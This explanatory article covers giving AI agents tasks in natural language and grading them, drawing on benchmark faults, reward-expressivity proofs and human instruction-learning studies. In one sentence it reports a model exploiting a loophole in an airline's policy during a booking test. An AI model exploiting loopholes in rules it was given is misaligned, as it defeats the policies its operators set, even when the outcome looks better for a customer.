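# Natural-language instructions for specifying and evaluating the tasks of AI agents, and what the knowledge compressed in language models adds

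## What it means to give an agent a task in words

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes a situation and chooses actions in it, such as a robot or a program that edits other programs. Researchers have used rewards, demonstrations and hand-written code to specify what an agent should do. With large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, they can often use a plain sentence instead, much as people do with one another.

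In a laboratory task such as picking the brighter of two things, a person needs to hear "choose the brighter one" only once, while a monkey has to discover the rule through reward. In *Rhesus monkeys use both eye and head gaze*, one of two lights brightened at random, and the monkeys learned to associate the change with a reward. The experimenters made the change smaller and briefer as the animals improved.

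*Stimulus Roving and Flankers Affect Perceptual Learning of Contrast Discrimination* (Chen, Sanayei and Thiele, 2014) describes a change to a rule of this kind. Two macaques had learned to judge whether a striped pattern had higher or lower contrast than a sample shown just before it, which always had a contrast of 30%. The researchers then varied the sample's contrast between 20, 30 and 40%. The new rule could be stated in one sentence, "Compare the pattern with the sample you have just seen," but the researchers "could not explicitly instruct" the animals and had to rely on reward. At first the monkeys kept judging against the old 30%. Training on the new version took 33 sessions over eight weeks for one monkey and 16 sessions over four weeks for the other. Only part of that time went on learning the rule, because the researchers continued training until performance levelled off.

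Glukhova, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *Sharing the spotlight*. They gave monkeys and people the same virtual-reality task, which was to steer towards a leaf shape and away from an hourglass shape. The monkeys needed about 30 sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, or 30 to 45 hours in total, while the people needed spoken instructions and a few minutes of practice. Some of the monkeys' hours probably went on learning to handle the trackball, which no sentence would have taught them, so even this comparison is a little unfair to them. Monkeys can learn quickly when the response comes naturally. In *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation*, two macaques that already knew how to hold their gaze learned within one session to look at a square that stood out by its brightness.

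But an experimenter can't switch a monkey to the opposite rule by telling it "now the dimmer one". Riveland and Pouget (2024), in *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, attribute part of this gap between humans and animals to the fact that experimenters can communicate with an animal without language only through positive and negative reinforcement.

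### The parts of an instructed task

Software offers a real example whose parts can all be inspected. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, or standard set of test problems, that OpenAI compiled in 2024 from 500 resolved bug reports and requests in open-source Python projects. One of its problems, pylint-4551, concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a program. A user noticed that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are notes declaring what kind of value a variable holds, such as text or a number. The user gave a three-line example and wrote that the output should contain something like "a : String". According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a model working on such a problem gets the user's text and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code.

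The agent is a language model together with the software that lets it open files, edit them and run commands. The task is the situation the agent acts in and what counts as success there. In this example, the situation is the old pylint code, and success is a pyreverse that shows the types without breaking anything that used to work. The instruction, here the user's report, is a description in ordinary language of what the agent should do, which it receives before or while it acts. The grader is the program, person or model that decides whether the agent succeeded. In SWE-bench Verified, the grader is a program made up of tests that the agent doesn't see. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after the fix, while others passed before and should still pass.

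Definitions of a task differ on whether it includes how the agent is told what to do. *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2016) defines a problem by its initial state, the goal states to reach and the failure states to avoid. It defines a task as a problem that someone has assigned to an agent, and the assignment includes how the agent learns of it, whether from a description, from hints, or only from reinforcement as it reaches certain states. By that definition, the monkey and the person in the brightness experiment have different tasks. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, defines a task more simply, as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. When judging instructions, it is better to keep the wording out of the definition of the task, so that the same task can have a good description, a bad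 one or none.

Zero-shot performance is how well an agent does a task from its instruction alone, with no worked examples and no practice on that task. It is hard to guarantee that a language model has had no practice. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested, from three companies, could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some items in SWE-bench Verified. A model that saw the answer in training may not be working zero-shot, even if it is given only the user's report.

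### One policy for many tasks

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its next action. Researchers usually write it as a probability for each possible action, given what the agent has observed so far. If they train an agent by reward on a single task, call it task *k*, its policy has the form

$$\pi_k(\text{action} \mid \text{observations})$$

Nothing inside the brackets mentions the task. The reward has shaped the agent's weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts, and the finished agent does task *k*. Another task means another round of training. An instruction-conditioned agent has a policy with one more input:

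$$\pi(\text{action} \mid \text{observations}, \text{instruction})$$

Now a different sentence can produce a different action while the observations and the weights stay as they were.

An agent needs the extra input when two tasks look alike. Riveland and Pouget trained simulated networks on 50 tasks like those psychologists use. In one, the network must respond towards the stimulus with the highest contrast, and in another towards the one with the lowest. The stimuli can be identical and the right answers opposite, so no policy that depends on the observations alone can do both. The researchers identified the task for the network with either an arbitrary label (one of 50 unrelated lists of numbers) or a sentence that a language model had turned into numbers. A label is enough to identify a task from a fixed set, but a new label carries no information about how to do a new task. A sentence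 describing the new task is made of words the network has met before. That is why *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (2019) includes generalising to unseen instructions in its description of an effective instruction-following agent.

An agent can receive an instruction and ignore it. If a test of a robot arm always starts with the arm beside the object the instruction is about, the arm could score well without the instruction. *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (2020) raises this problem about earlier tests, which started the robot where a demonstration of the same task had begun. It instead started every trial from the same neutral position. Policies trained on relabelled "play" data still performed well after this change, but policies trained on conventional demonstrations did not. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated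 Worlds* (2024), which studies agents that follow instructions in video games, similarly recommends testing an agent with several different instructions from one starting state.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* that task success measures a complete system, including its vision and motor control, so it cannot by itself show what the language contributed. Researchers can test that contribution separately, though. Of the 105 papers on robots and similar agents that Guo, Li and colleagues reviewed, 85 had a matched comparison that isolated at least one role claimed for language.

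### How a language model becomes an agent

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. It gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, says the training text usually runs to trillions of tokens, largely from the web, plus books, academic papers and computer code. At each position the network predicts the next token, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), training maximises the average over the corpus of $\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Nobody has to label the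 text, because it already contains the correct next token. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) attributes the model's linguistic knowledge, its factual knowledge and the beginnings of reasoning to this stage. Coding theory can describe pretraining exactly as compression. Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given "Explain photosynthesis in simple terms", it might well produce another exam question rather than an explanation.

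Instruction tuning changes that by continuing to train the model to predict the next token, but on instructions paired with good responses. Barolo puts the number of such examples at roughly 13,000 for InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, and often in the millions for later ones. Reinforcement learning usually follows, with rewards from a second network that predicts human preferences or from an automatic check. Developers therefore still use reward, but they apply it before the user types in a task, and mostly on other tasks. The model still outputs only text. To turn it into an agent, developers add what Anthropic calls a harness, which is software that repeatedly treats certain outputs as commands, such as opening a file or running the tests, carries them out, and returns the results to the model as text. Some tuning data includes these exchanges. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical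 Report* (2026) describes recording whole coding sessions, with edits, tool calls and test outcomes, so that the model would learn the cycle of editing and testing as well as the finished answer. In the terms of the policy formula, the instruction and the observations are both text inputs to the model, and the actions are its text output.

### Two descriptions of one task

That formula does not include the grader. Someone writes the grader separately, often for another purpose, and it amounts to a second description of the task.

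In the pyreverse case, the two descriptions don't match. The developer who fixed the problem wrote a helper function called get_annotation, and the tests import it by name. The function isn't in the user's report. An agent can make pyreverse draw exactly the diagram the user wanted and still fail the tests with an import error because it gave its function a different name.

*TestJack* (2026) has a notation that helps to locate the fault. Write $P$ for the written request, $T_0$ for the benchmark's tests and $G$ for the reference solution, and let $\mathcal{B}$ of each be the set of behaviours that it pins down. The request counts as requiring what it states, plus whatever follows implicitly from it and from the documented behaviour of the code. Then, in a sound benchmark,

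$$\mathcal{B}(T_0) \subseteq \mathcal{B}(P) \subseteq \mathcal{B}(G)$$

When both inclusions hold, the tests check part of what the request requires, and the reference solution does everything required plus some incidental things that the request left open. The name get_annotation is incidental, so it belongs to $\mathcal{B}(G)$ and not to $\mathcal{B}(P)$, but the tests check it anyway and the left-hand inclusion fails. This mistake is easy to make when the same developer writes the tests and the fix. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) gives another example, in which a bug report describes a crash on an out-of-range year and the tests require the output "0-0-0", which appears nowhere in the bug report.

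OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found material faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functionality that the description leaves out. OpenAI chose these problems because a model kept failing them, so the rate does not apply to the other 362 in the set. But even if all of those were sound, about 82 of the 500, or one in six, would be faulty, although experts had already screened the set for such faults.

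Graders also accept work they should reject. The left-hand inclusion allows the tests to check very little, so a patch can pass while breaking something the request requires. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* reports such a case from the web framework Django, where the official tests missed a fault in how a patch handled explicit ordering of database results. Sometimes neither description captures what the person wanted. Anthropic mentions a flight-booking test that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed after finding a loophole in the airline's policy and serving the customer better than the expected answer would have.

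A household robot's task may have no grader until someone builds one. "Put the cup near the plate" is a good instruction, but a program that checks it needs the positions of both objects and a number for "near", which the programmer has to choose. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), on agents in a simulated playroom, states that in general no program can check whether an interaction of this kind succeeded. The researchers wrote checks for six simple types of request and described them as approximations to human judgement. *Action- and Language-Conditioned Video Assessment for Embodied Control* (2026) notes that evaluation rules still often need things such as hand-engineered task logic and access to hidden information about the environment.

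*RoboPlayground* (2026) automates some of this work. A user describes a task in a sentence, and a language model turns the sentence into a simulated scene with success conditions written in code. But those conditions are based on the language model's interpretation of the sentence, which may differ from the user's.

### Three claims to test

The case for putting tasks into words, and for judging agents by how well they do them, rests on three claims that need separate evidence. One is that language is a convenient interface for people and machines. The monkeys spent 30 to 45 hours on a task that people picked up in minutes, which supports the claim for people. But convenience for the speaker helps little if the sentence leaves too much open, and that depends on how much a sentence can specify (in effect, how many bits it carries) compared with a reward, a demonstration or a piece of code.

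Another claim is that short instructions are enough because the knowledge a model has compressed from text supplies the rest. The pyreverse report leaves out what Python is, what a class diagram looks like and where to find the code that draws one. An agent that succeeds must get this information elsewhere, and pretraining is the obvious candidate. But instruction tuning and reinforcement learning may contribute more than the claim allows, and the model may have seen the task before.

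The remaining claim is that agents should therefore be scored on how well they follow varied instructions. That inference is the weak point, because words could be an excellent way to give an agent a task and still be a poor basis for scoring the result, if the grader rejects work that followed the instruction.

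## How much a sentence specifies compared with rewards, demonstrations and code

Suppose a household robot can perform 8 actions on 32 objects in 4 places, which makes 8 × 32 × 4 = 1,024 possible tasks. If its owner wants one of these tasks and each is equally likely, the owner has to convey $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

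If the owner can only reward the robot or not after each attempt, each attempt gives at most 1 bit, so the robot needs at least 10 attempts. To finish in 10, it would have to find an action each time that would earn a reward under half of the remaining possible tasks. Usually, though, an attempt tests only one task. The first attempt then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of succeeding and yields about 0.011 bits on average, and the robot needs about 512 attempts on average to find the right task. The owner could speed this up by giving a point for each correct part. The robot could then search for the action, the object and the place separately and would need at most about 40 attempts, but someone has to design such a scheme.

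A robot's owner can specify a task with the words "rinse cup kitchen" before the robot has moved. The words select one of 8 actions (3 bits), one of 32 objects (5 bits) and one of 4 places (2 bits), or 10 bits in total.

This works only if the robot already knows the words. If it knows which words name actions, objects and places but not what each one means, there are 8! × 32! × 4! possible dictionaries. Picking out the right one takes about 138 bits, nearly 14 times as many as specifying a task. But the robot has to learn the dictionary only once and can then use it for all 1,024 tasks, whereas with rewards the search starts again for every new task.

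Real tasks don't come from a fixed list, so nobody can count the bits needed to specify them this precisely. Bit counts also measure only how fast a channel could specify a task, and some channels can't specify certain tasks at all.

### Tasks that a reward cannot express

A developer who specifies a task by reward supplies a number after each step, and the agent must work out which behaviour brings the highest total. The reward is usually Markov, meaning it depends only on the current situation and the latest action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that no Markov reward can specify certain quite simple tasks.

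One of their examples amounts to the following. An agent visits two rooms, each with a red and a green button, and has to press red in one room and green in the other, in whichever order it likes. Let the designer pay $a$ for red and $b$ for green in the left room, and $c$ for red and $d$ for green in the right room. The two correct behaviours earn $a+d$ and $b+c$, and the two wrong ones earn $a+c$ and $b+d$. But

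$$(a+d)+(b+c)=(a+c)+(b+d)$$

so the correct behaviours can't both earn more than both of the wrong ones, whatever numbers the designer picks. Yet "press a different button in each room" is a perfectly clear instruction.

A Markov reward can't express "always move in the same direction" for a similar reason when the agent's situation is just its position on a grid. If going left and going up are both best on every square, so is any mixture of the two, and the agent can zigzag without losing reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds the task of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. No Markov reward can make that the only best policy, because an agent that gets the same reward for all three moves does just as well by playing rock every time.

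Abel and colleagues also found failures beyond these contrived-looking tasks. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether some reward could make exactly those policies the best ones. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets failed. More passed when the acceptable policies had to beat all the others but didn't have to be equally good. They also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The designer has to know the environment, though, because a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

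A reward that depends on the past avoids the problem. In the two rooms, the designer can pay for the second press only if it differs from the first. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show how general this solution is. They start from a person's preferences between possible histories, meaning complete records of what the agent observed and did. If the preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, there is a utility $u$ for every history, and the reward for a new step $t$ after a history $h$ can simply be the gain in utility:

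$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$$

This reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. For the reward to be Markov, meaning that it doesn't depend on earlier steps, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom about how the value of a history changes when another step precedes it. So the limit that Abel and colleagues found applies to Markov rewards, and a few lines of code can check either of the tasks above by inspecting the whole record.

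Choosing the right reward values is a separate difficulty, and in practice probably the bigger one. Abel and colleagues cite an earlier complaint that it is hard to assign meaningful values to scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. A person can tell a household robot to be careful with the walls without working out how much worse a scuff is than a dropped fork, but the robot then has to make that judgement itself.

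### What a demonstration leaves open

A demonstrator supplies an example of the right behaviour, and the learner has to infer which features of it matter. If a teacher picks up a pink circle, the learner can't tell whether the teacher chose it for its colour, its shape, or both.

In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) compared teaching through language with teaching by demonstration. In their first experiment, 208 pairs of people played a game with eight kinds of object, which differed in colour, shape and fill. Some kinds were worth one point and the others minus one. The learner had eight seconds each round to collect objects without being shown their values. The teacher could see the values, and after each round either sent the learner text messages or replayed the level while the learner watched. After ten rounds, the learner had to give the value of each kind.

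Words and demonstrations both worked well for teaching the simplest rules, which depended on one feature. Both did worse with harder rules, such as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", but accuracy dropped faster with demonstrations. The regression in the paper implies that, at average difficulty, learners taught in words had roughly twice the odds of a correct answer. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) reports a similar pattern in artificial agents trained to teach one another, where demonstrations worked better on easy tasks and language worked better on harder ones.

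Words lose their advantage when teacher and learner don't see the same things. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) used an earlier version of the game in which some teachers could see only how many points each object was worth, not its colour or shape. Their learners averaged 59 points when taught in words, the same as people with no teacher, and 105 when the teacher played demonstration rounds instead. When teachers could see everything, learners scored about 100 with either method. The teachers who couldn't see the colours resorted to messages like "top left corner is the best", which didn't help in the next round because the objects had moved. A second experiment in the 2023 paper, with 284 pairs, confirmed that hiding the features hurt teaching in words far more than teaching by demonstration. Likewise, the three words in the robot example carried 10 bits only because both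 sides already had words for the things that mattered.

Demonstrators can make their examples clearer. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), people moved across a grid of coloured tiles, either just to do the task or to show someone else how it worked. Those showing the task revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 for those only doing it, and spent more time on the coloured tiles the learner needed to know about. A learner that knows the demonstration is meant to teach can learn more from it, but one that merely copies will copy the detours too. People also don't always make this effort. In the second 2023 experiment, 75% of the demonstrations simply achieved the highest possible score.

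All of these experiments used sorting rules that English has good words for. People who teach dance, martial arts or surgery rely heavily on showing, as Sumers and colleagues acknowledge, even though those fields have large vocabularies. A demonstration may well teach a robot how hard to grip an egg better than any sentence could.

### What words add

Suppose a guide tells someone learning to pick mushrooms, "If you find a blue one, leave it." This short sentence combines a general category, a condition and a negation, and it refers to a mushroom that may not be in sight. The guide can't demonstrate the rule where no blue mushrooms grow. Where they do grow, a learner who sees the guide walk past one can't tell whether it is poisonous or just less tasty than others. A learner with only rewards to go on would have to pick one to find out.

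Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, used mushrooms to compare two ways of advising someone. They use "instruction" in a narrow sense, for a sentence that names an action, such as "take the spotted red one". A "description" gives the value of a feature, such as "blue is worth −2". An instruction is best for the choice at hand, but if that mushroom isn't in the next patch, it is no help there. A description may help less now but applies everywhere. For a learner who will make $H$ choices, the researchers assume that a helpful speaker maximises

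$$U=\frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}+\left(1-\frac{1}{H}\right)U_{\text{future}}$$

where $U_{\text{present}}$ is the reward the learner can expect in the current patch and $U_{\text{future}}$ is the average over patches it might visit later. With $H=1$ only the present counts. As $H$ grows, the future takes over and descriptions win.

People behaved much as the formula predicts. In an experiment, 99 participants each guided 28 tourists, choosing one piece of advice per tourist from a menu. Each tourist would visit one patch that the guide could see, then zero, one or three that the guide couldn't see. Guides mostly chose instructions when there was only the visible patch and descriptions when there were more, and 96 of the 99 used both.

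The researchers then gave this advice to simulated learners that also learned from their own rewards. Over 25 choices, a learner without advice lost 12.14 points compared with always picking the best mushroom. With one piece of advice, taken literally, it lost 10.23. The loss fell to 9.42 for a learner that reasoned about why the guide had chosen those words and knew how many patches the guide had in mind. So a single sentence removed about a fifth of the loss, and the learner had to learn the rest of what it needed from rewards. The guides had to pick their advice from a menu, though, and real advice can be much richer.

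In *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021) had people describe how to solve 400 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), writing whatever they liked. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how to turn the first grid of each pair into the second, and does the same to a new grid. One participant saw the examples and wrote a description of the procedure, and another tried to solve the puzzle from only that description and the new grid. The study had 323 participants, and for 354 of the 400 puzzles (88%), at least one description was enough for another participant to solve the puzzle.

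That shows words can specify nearly all of these tasks, but not that people usually manage it. Readers produced the right grid only about half the time, even after the researchers had discarded descriptions that their own writers couldn't follow. A large part of specifying a task is working out what to write.

The descriptions that worked were quite different from programs. Acquaviva and colleagues labelled 532 phrases from them and found three kinds that were about equally common: steps to carry out, descriptions of what kind of thing to look for, and ways to check the result. Writers also often repeated a step in different words. They seem to have used many of their words to prevent misunderstanding, so a good instruction carries fewer bits than its length would allow.

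The software of the time could make little use of this redundancy. Acquaviva and colleagues built a programming language with 103 operations for these puzzles and trained a system to find a program in it that matched a description. The system solved at most 1 of 183 test puzzles from the words alone, 18 from the original examples alone, and 22 from both. The examples helped because they let it check each candidate program. These results are for 2021 methods and don't show what current models can do with the same descriptions, but they do show that a description can be complete for a human reader and almost useless to a machine that lacks the reader's concepts.

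### How many labelled examples a prompt is worth

Around the same time, *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021) directly measured the value of a few words to a language model. Developers then usually adapted a model to each task by training it further on labelled examples, and the standard method was to attach a new, untrained output layer. The alternative was a prompt that turned the task into filling a blank. For one reading test, the model got a passage about posthumous marriage, the words "Based on the previous passage", the question of whether one can marry a dead person in France, and a blank to fill with "yes" or "no".

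Le Scao and Rush trained RoBERTa-large with and without a prompt on growing numbers of examples, in 1,892 runs. They then measured how many more examples the version without a prompt needed to reach the same accuracy, and averaged this difference over the range of accuracies that both versions reached.

| Test | Advantage of the prompt, in labelled examples |
|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 3,506 ± 536 |
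| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 752 ± 46 |
| RTE (a smaller test similar to MNLI) | 282 ± 34 |
| CB (another small test of the same kind) | 90 ± 2 |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | −424 ± 74 |

The prompt hurt performance on WiC. On the other tasks it was worth tens to thousands of examples, but the words themselves probably didn't contain that much information. On MNLI the prompt was worth 3,506 examples, each with one of three labels. That many labels could carry at most about 5,600 bits, and they would carry less if, as is the case here, they overlap a good deal in what they teach. Ten words picked at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 carry about 156 bits. The gap suggests that the prompt mostly helped the model use what it had already learned from text.

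A control experiment supports this. Le Scao and Rush replaced answer words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names. On CB, with at most 250 training examples, nearly all of the prompt's benefit vanished. On MNLI the prompt was still worth 3,355 training examples, so the meaning of the answer words hardly mattered there. The wording of the rest of the prompt rarely made much difference either. The exact figures come from a small model that needed extra training for each task, so they wouldn't carry over to current models, which people mostly use without such training.

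### Dijkstra's objection

A programmer who writes code specifies every step, so the computer has nothing to infer. The programmer must therefore foresee every case, and the computer carries out any mistake exactly as written. People have long hoped to avoid this by programming in ordinary language. In the 1990s, Attempto Controlled English was a compromise, a subset of English strict enough for a machine to parse, but according to *FASTRIC* (2025) it lost the naturalness that was the reason for using English, and it didn't scale.

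The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought programming in natural language was a mistake. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1978), he argued that changing the interface between people and machines can add work on both sides, rather than just shifting it from one to the other, because the two also have to communicate across the interface. He therefore favoured narrow interfaces, which allow few kinds of message. A text in a formal language has to obey a few simple rules, which exclude a great deal of nonsense. When high-level programming languages replaced raw machine code, many silly mistakes began to produce an error message instead of a wrong answer. English has no such check, and Dijkstra thought its naturalness amounted to the ease of making "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". He also appealed to the history of mathematics, which in his account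 stalled whenever it relied on words and advanced rapidly in Europe once people had good symbols.

Dijkstra guessed that machines programmed in our native tongues would be "as damned difficult to make as they would be to use". Companies have since made them, so the dispute is now about how difficult they are to use.

Brooker (2025), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, accepts in *On the success of 'natural language programming'* that prose is ambiguous. His example is a common bug in Paxos, a method for getting computers on a network to agree, which came from an ambiguity in the published description. But he argues that almost all programs have always started as a request in ordinary language. This works because programmers use common sense and ask questions. If a customer wants the daily average, the programmer asks whether that is the mean or the median. Language models let people have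 this conversation with the computer, and people can still write formal code where exactness matters. Brooker thinks Dijkstra's followers are wrong to imagine a vague request being turned into a perfect program in one step.

Internet standards support Brooker up to a point, since they are written in English and the internet works. The standards for 5G mobile networks, which billions of people use, also describe their procedures in prose. But *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) notes that the internet's old rule that programs should be liberal in what they accept often hid flaws in the specifications.

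Models can also follow instructions less accurately as a conversation goes on. *FASTRIC* cites a 2024 test in which instructions accumulated over several turns, and the accuracy of leading models fell from 87.7% on the first turn to 70.7% on the third. Newer models may do better, but a long conversation still gives the agent more requirements to satisfy at once.

Syme (2025) gives a different reply in *What Kind of Programming is Natural Language Programming?*, arguing that what critics call ambiguity is often useful generality. The owner who wants the cup rinsed usually doesn't care which way the handle points afterwards. A program for the robot's arm has to specify the direction anyway, while a sentence can leave it open and save the bits needed to specify it. This seems right as long as the speaker is indifferent. Problems arise when the speaker does care but hasn't noticed that the sentence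 leaves the direction open, which no grammar can detect.

Gonzalez (2026) sides with Dijkstra in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code*, citing a recent case. OpenAI had published Symphony, a program for managing coding agents, with a prose specification that users could give to an agent of their choice to build their own version. Gonzalez found that much of the specification was effectively code. It listed database fields one by one, gave formulas for delays between retries, and in places contained pseudocode. The specification was also a sixth as long as the finished program. When Gonzalez asked Anthropic's coding agent to build a version from it in the programming language Haskell, the result had several bugs. Even after fixes, it made no progress on a request to create an empty repository.

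This is one attempt, in a less common language, and a sixth of the length is still a large reduction. But it fits Dijkstra's argument that the precision has to come from somewhere. If the writer doesn't supply it, the agent has to guess, and it guesses well only when the writer wanted the usual choice.

The precision can also come from something other than the prose. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Paul Dix on a project in which AI wrote a million lines of code and refined them over a couple of months into software that now runs on millions of developers' machines. Dix calls this mind-blowing, and it is far more than Dijkstra would have expected from a machine instructed in English. But the AI was translating an existing program from one programming language to another, so it could compare its work with the original at every step. The prose gave the direction, and the old program, which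 was a formal text, settled the details. Dix thinks that dwelling on this understates the achievement, and he concludes that people should build a way to verify the result as well as give good directions.

Some systems use a language model to write the formal text. Guo and colleagues describe ViLaIn, which turns an instruction and a view of the scene into a list of objects, a starting state and a goal, in a formal language that planning software can read. A person can then check this version of the task before the robot moves. *Djinnlang* (2026) goes further towards Dijkstra's narrow interface, with a programming language in which people write only formal specifications, each of which needs a proof that it is unambiguous. A language model then writes the code and a proof that the code meets the specification. The programmer never has to read the code but still has to state exactly what it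 should do, and generating the code and its proof is currently expensive.

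## How people and other animals act on instructions

People can often turn instructions into behaviour at the first attempt. *Rapid instructed task learning* (Cole, Laurent and Stocco, 2012) reviews research on this ability, defined as quickly learning a new rule or task from instructions, typically on the first trial. By the second trial, a person also remembers the first, and behaviour changes sharply between the two, even when the person does other tasks in between. Because a task is new to a person only once, researchers give each participant many small new tasks and average the results.

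### From hearing a rule to carrying it out

Cole and colleagues distinguish an instruction stage from the first execution. In the instruction stage, someone who hears "point left when you see a red hat" interprets the words, which probably activates the brain's representations of red hats and of pointing left. The listener then has to keep the link between them ready until a red hat appears. With a more abstract instruction, such as "point left when you see clothing", some of the preparation has to wait until the first execution, when the listener can see the object and judge whether it counts as clothing.

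Much of this work seems to happen in the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the front of the brain. In the 1960s, the neuropsychologists Brenda Milner and Alexander Luria found that people with damage there could have normal language and seem to understand and remember instructions, yet be unable to carry them out. Milner also gave a maze task with complicated rules to patients with damage to various parts of the brain. Patients with damage to the hippocampus, which stores new long-term memories, could learn and use the rules, and only those with lateral prefrontal damage could not.

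Cole and colleagues propose that people can follow new instructions quickly because brain regions further back, which represent what the words mean, have many connections to the lateral prefrontal cortex. On this account, an instruction can activate matching patterns in the lateral prefrontal cortex within moments, and the prefrontal cortex can join patterns that have never occurred together. A person with 100 concepts can form 4,950 pairs or 161,700 triplets, far more than anyone could practise one by one.

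Brain imaging fits parts of this account. *Neural representation of newly instructed rule identities during early implementation trials* (Ruge, Schäfer and colleagues, 2019) reports that when people were given arbitrary rules such as "for coffee, press red button", activity patterns specific to individual rules appeared in the lower part of the lateral prefrontal cortex from the first trial on. The 2012 review also describes a study in which activity spread from the middle of the lateral prefrontal cortex towards the front when people prepared for a new task, and in the opposite direction when they prepared for a practised one. Cole and colleagues take this to mean that people assemble a new task from its parts, but recall a practised task as a whole and use it to activate the parts. This interpretation is plausible, but researchers disagree about how the region is organised from front to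 back.

### Sixty new tasks in one session

If people build new tasks out of old parts, the same part should produce similar brain activity whatever it is combined with. *Rapid transfer of abstract rules to novel contexts* (Cole, Etzel and colleagues, 2011) tested this prediction with 14 people aged 19 to 29.

Each task combined three rules. The first named a property, such as "sweet" or "loud". The second set how to compare two words on that property. For instance, "same" was true if both words had the property or both lacked it. The third named the finger to press if the comparison was true, and the neighbouring finger meant false. With the instruction "sweet, same, left index", a participant who saw "grape" and then "apple" had to press with the left index finger. After "raspberry" and "skin", the left middle finger was correct. There were four rules of each kind, which made 4 × 4 × 4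 = 64 tasks.

Participants first spent two hours practising four of the 64 tasks, which together used each of the 12 rules exactly once. Up to a week later, they did all 64 in a brain scanner, with three trials for each of the 60 new ones. They got 92% right on the new tasks and 93% on the practised ones. Guessing between the two fingers would have given about 50%.

The researchers then trained a program to recognise which of the four comparison rules a person was using from activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex. They trained it only on scans from the practised tasks and tested it on the new ones. It picked the right rule 31% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The signal was weak but very unlikely to be an accident, since only about one in 1,000 runs with shuffled labels would be expected to do as well. When the program used only scans taken while people were reading the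 instruction, it still beat chance on the left side of the brain, at 29%. This suggests that at least some of the pattern for a rule such as "same" was present before people had any words to compare.

The researchers lost the records of the practice sessions to a technical fault, so they measured the benefit of practice in another group of 28 people, who had less time to prepare and respond. Before practice, this group got 58% right on their first trials of the tasks they would practise, excluding the very first task, when they were still getting used to the format. After practice, they got 71% right on their first trials of new combinations. The improvement was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). But 58% is not far above guessing, which suggests that people under time pressure need some practice with the parts before they can follow an instruction well.

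All 64 tasks also have the same structure, in which people judge two words, compare the answers and press a button. Yeon, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Task learning is subserved by a domain-general brain network*, point out that such studies can't show whether quite different tasks rely on the same brain areas. They had 45 people learn six tasks, including judging the tilt of a striped pattern, rating their own confidence and typing sequences of digits. Participants first saw each task in the scanner, with brief instructions on the screen. For all six tasks, the same network of frontal and parietal regions was more active early in learning. This makes a general mechanism more likely, but the study compared the first 30 trials with the next 30, so the comparison covers practice as well as instruction.

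### How reusable the parts are

*Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (Ito, Klinger and colleagues, 2022) looked more closely at how much recombining rules lowers performance. Compositional generalisation means handling a new combination of familiar parts, as when someone who knows "red" and "apple" understands "red apple". The study's 64 tasks had the same three-part structure but used coloured bars and tones, with logical rules such as "both" and "either". Participants again practised four tasks beforehand.

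| Kind of task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Practised | 87.67% |
| New, with two rules from the same practised task | 84.86% |
| New, with each rule from a different practised task | 83.48% |

Chance accuracy was 25%, so people could do the new tasks. But they did slightly worse the less a task resembled one they had practised. If they had reused the rules perfectly, the combination would have made no difference. For 10 of the 12 rules, accuracy on new tasks also rose as people gained experience with the individual rule. The other two, "both" and "either", probably had little room for improvement.

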